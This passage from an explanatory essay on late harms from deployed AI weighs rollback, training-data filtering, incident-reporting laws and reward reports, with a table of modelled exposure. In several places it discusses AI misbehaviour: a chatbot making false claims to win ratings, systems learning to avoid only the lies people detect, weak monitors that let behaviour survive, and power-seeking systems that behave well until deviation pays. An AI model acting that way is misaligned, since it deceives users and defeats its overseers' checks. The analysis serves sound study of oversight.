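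Rollback shortens removal, to about a day in the GPT-4o case, but it does not change downloaded copies or help people who have already acted on the old advice. The behaviour can also return after a rollback. In the illustration, the original version already showed the behaviour in 1% of answers. If the store restored that version and kept training on the same ratings without the new evidence, the behaviour would return to 65% in another 26 weeks.

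Filtering the training data reduces the share of a successor's answers that show the harmful behaviour at the start. Suppose a filter removes nine-tenths of the bad examples and the successor starts at 0.1% instead of 1%. With the same 26-week blind period, the behaviour peaks at 15% instead of 65%, and exposure falls from about 15.5 to 2.5 full-share weeks (one full-share week is equivalent to a week in which every answer shows the behaviour). However, the filter only delays the growth by 11.5 weeks. The rarer behaviour could plausibly also take 11.5 weeks longer to detect, in which case the gain would disappear.

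A filter must also detect what it is meant to remove, which was easy with the goblins and much harder in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because whatever the monitor cannot detect survives. The same could happen if a developer applies a filter in every round of training.

### Duties to report incidents

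Laws can shorten the time between a company discovering a harm and others learning of it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

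The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets more exact deadlines for a first report by the companies that sign it.

| Incident | Deadline under the EU code |
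|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The AI Act sets similar deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but these deadlines do not yet apply in practice.

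The Californian reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the European ones run from when it learns that its model was involved. If a harm takes 20 weeks to appear and six more to trace, the 26-week blind period is already over by then. Deadlines would mainly help in cases like the Medicare portal, where notification took up to two months after the discovery.

The Californian definition also leaves out most slow harms. It covers death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. If ten thousand people each lost part of a pension over ten years, that would not be a single incident in any obvious sense. The European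 definition is broader, and the code explicitly includes mental health. But if a user gradually loses touch with friends, a company may never recognise this as serious harm or connect it with its model.

Drug safety suggests requiring less evidence before reporting a harm. For most of the drug withdrawals described earlier, the best evidence was a handful of case reports, and no single doctor could have seen the pattern. If AI companies reported suspected late harms before they had established a cause, a regulator could combine cases from several companies, though it would also receive many false alarms.

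Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose that developers write a report before any incident, recording which feedback the system learns from, what it optimises, why they chose that, and which findings after release would require a revision. For the shopping chatbot, the report would state that training used end-of-chat ratings, so an analyst investigating returned televisions could start there. A report might also speed up decisions like Facebook's, because the company would have agreed on the conditions for a change before it had grown used to the engagement. But the reports are voluntary, so developers can choose not to write them, and a developer cannot list a harm it hasn't thought of.

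### What the remedies save in the 78-week example

The table uses the growth model to make a rough comparison. In the middle columns, the behaviour starts at 1% of answers, as in the original illustration. In the last column, it starts at 50%, as it might if a developer released it to everybody in one update. Rollback here means complete and immediate removal.

| Change | Correction lag | Exposure, starting at 1% | Exposure, starting at 50% |
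|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 weeks | 15.5 full-share weeks | 67.7 |
| Blind period of 20 weeks | 60 weeks | 6.4 | 49.9 |
| Blind period of 13 weeks | 39 weeks | 1.8 | 29.7 |
| Rollback at week 26 | 26 weeks | 5.2 | 22.6 |
| Blind period of 13 weeks, then rollback | 13 weeks | 0.6 | 9.9 |

Halving the blind period from 26 weeks to 13 halves the correction lag but cuts exposure by almost nine-tenths, because the behaviour is still rare in the first 13 weeks and spreads mostly in the next 13. Starting a slow correction at week 13 therefore prevents more harm than a perfect rollback at week 26.

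When a behaviour is common from the start, removing it fast matters more than preventing its early growth, because there is little growth left to prevent. A developer doesn't know in advance how common a behaviour will be at the start, which is a reason to keep old versions available as well as to look for early indicators.

Watching for the harm itself can achieve only the 20-week blind period. The 13-week period requires a warning seven weeks before the first harm appears, and the table's figure holds only if that warning is correct.

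### When visible failures lead to correction

Some people expect these remedies to improve without much planning, because each failure teaches companies and governments to do better. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes this argument seriously, although he is writing about AI systems that seek power and not about slow harm to users. After a serious incident, he expects product recalls, new laws, changes in the market and perhaps international agreements. A sufficiently frightening failure could lead to bans that would have seemed impossible beforehand. There are precedents, such as the decline of nuclear power in the United States after well-known accidents. (Carlsmith thinks that this decline may have done more harm than good, so a strong reaction is not always a well-aimed one.)

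He thinks such corrections could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he describes several ways they could fail. If AI capabilities rise very quickly, people have less time to learn from one failure before the next, more serious one. A late harm makes this worse, because what people learn from it is about a model that the developer replaced long ago.

Competition can also discourage correction. If safer methods make a system slower or less capable, a cautious company loses ground to a careless one unless they coordinate. Copies can also be hard to eradicate once they have spread to an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. The comparison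 fits late harms from AI rather well, since the people who benefit from the behaviour are seldom the ones it will harm.

A correction may also remove only the visible part of a problem. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. In that case, the shopping chatbot would stop making false claims that a customer can check on the day of delivery, but would still make false claims about how long the television will last.

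Finally, people have to see a failure while they can still act on it. Carlsmith worries about systems that behave well after release until seeking power is worth the risk. A late harm can stay hidden even when the system has no such strategy, and it may be irreversible by the time anyone recognises it. For example, people who had caught kuru as children went on dying of it for half a century after their communities stopped eating the dead at funerals.
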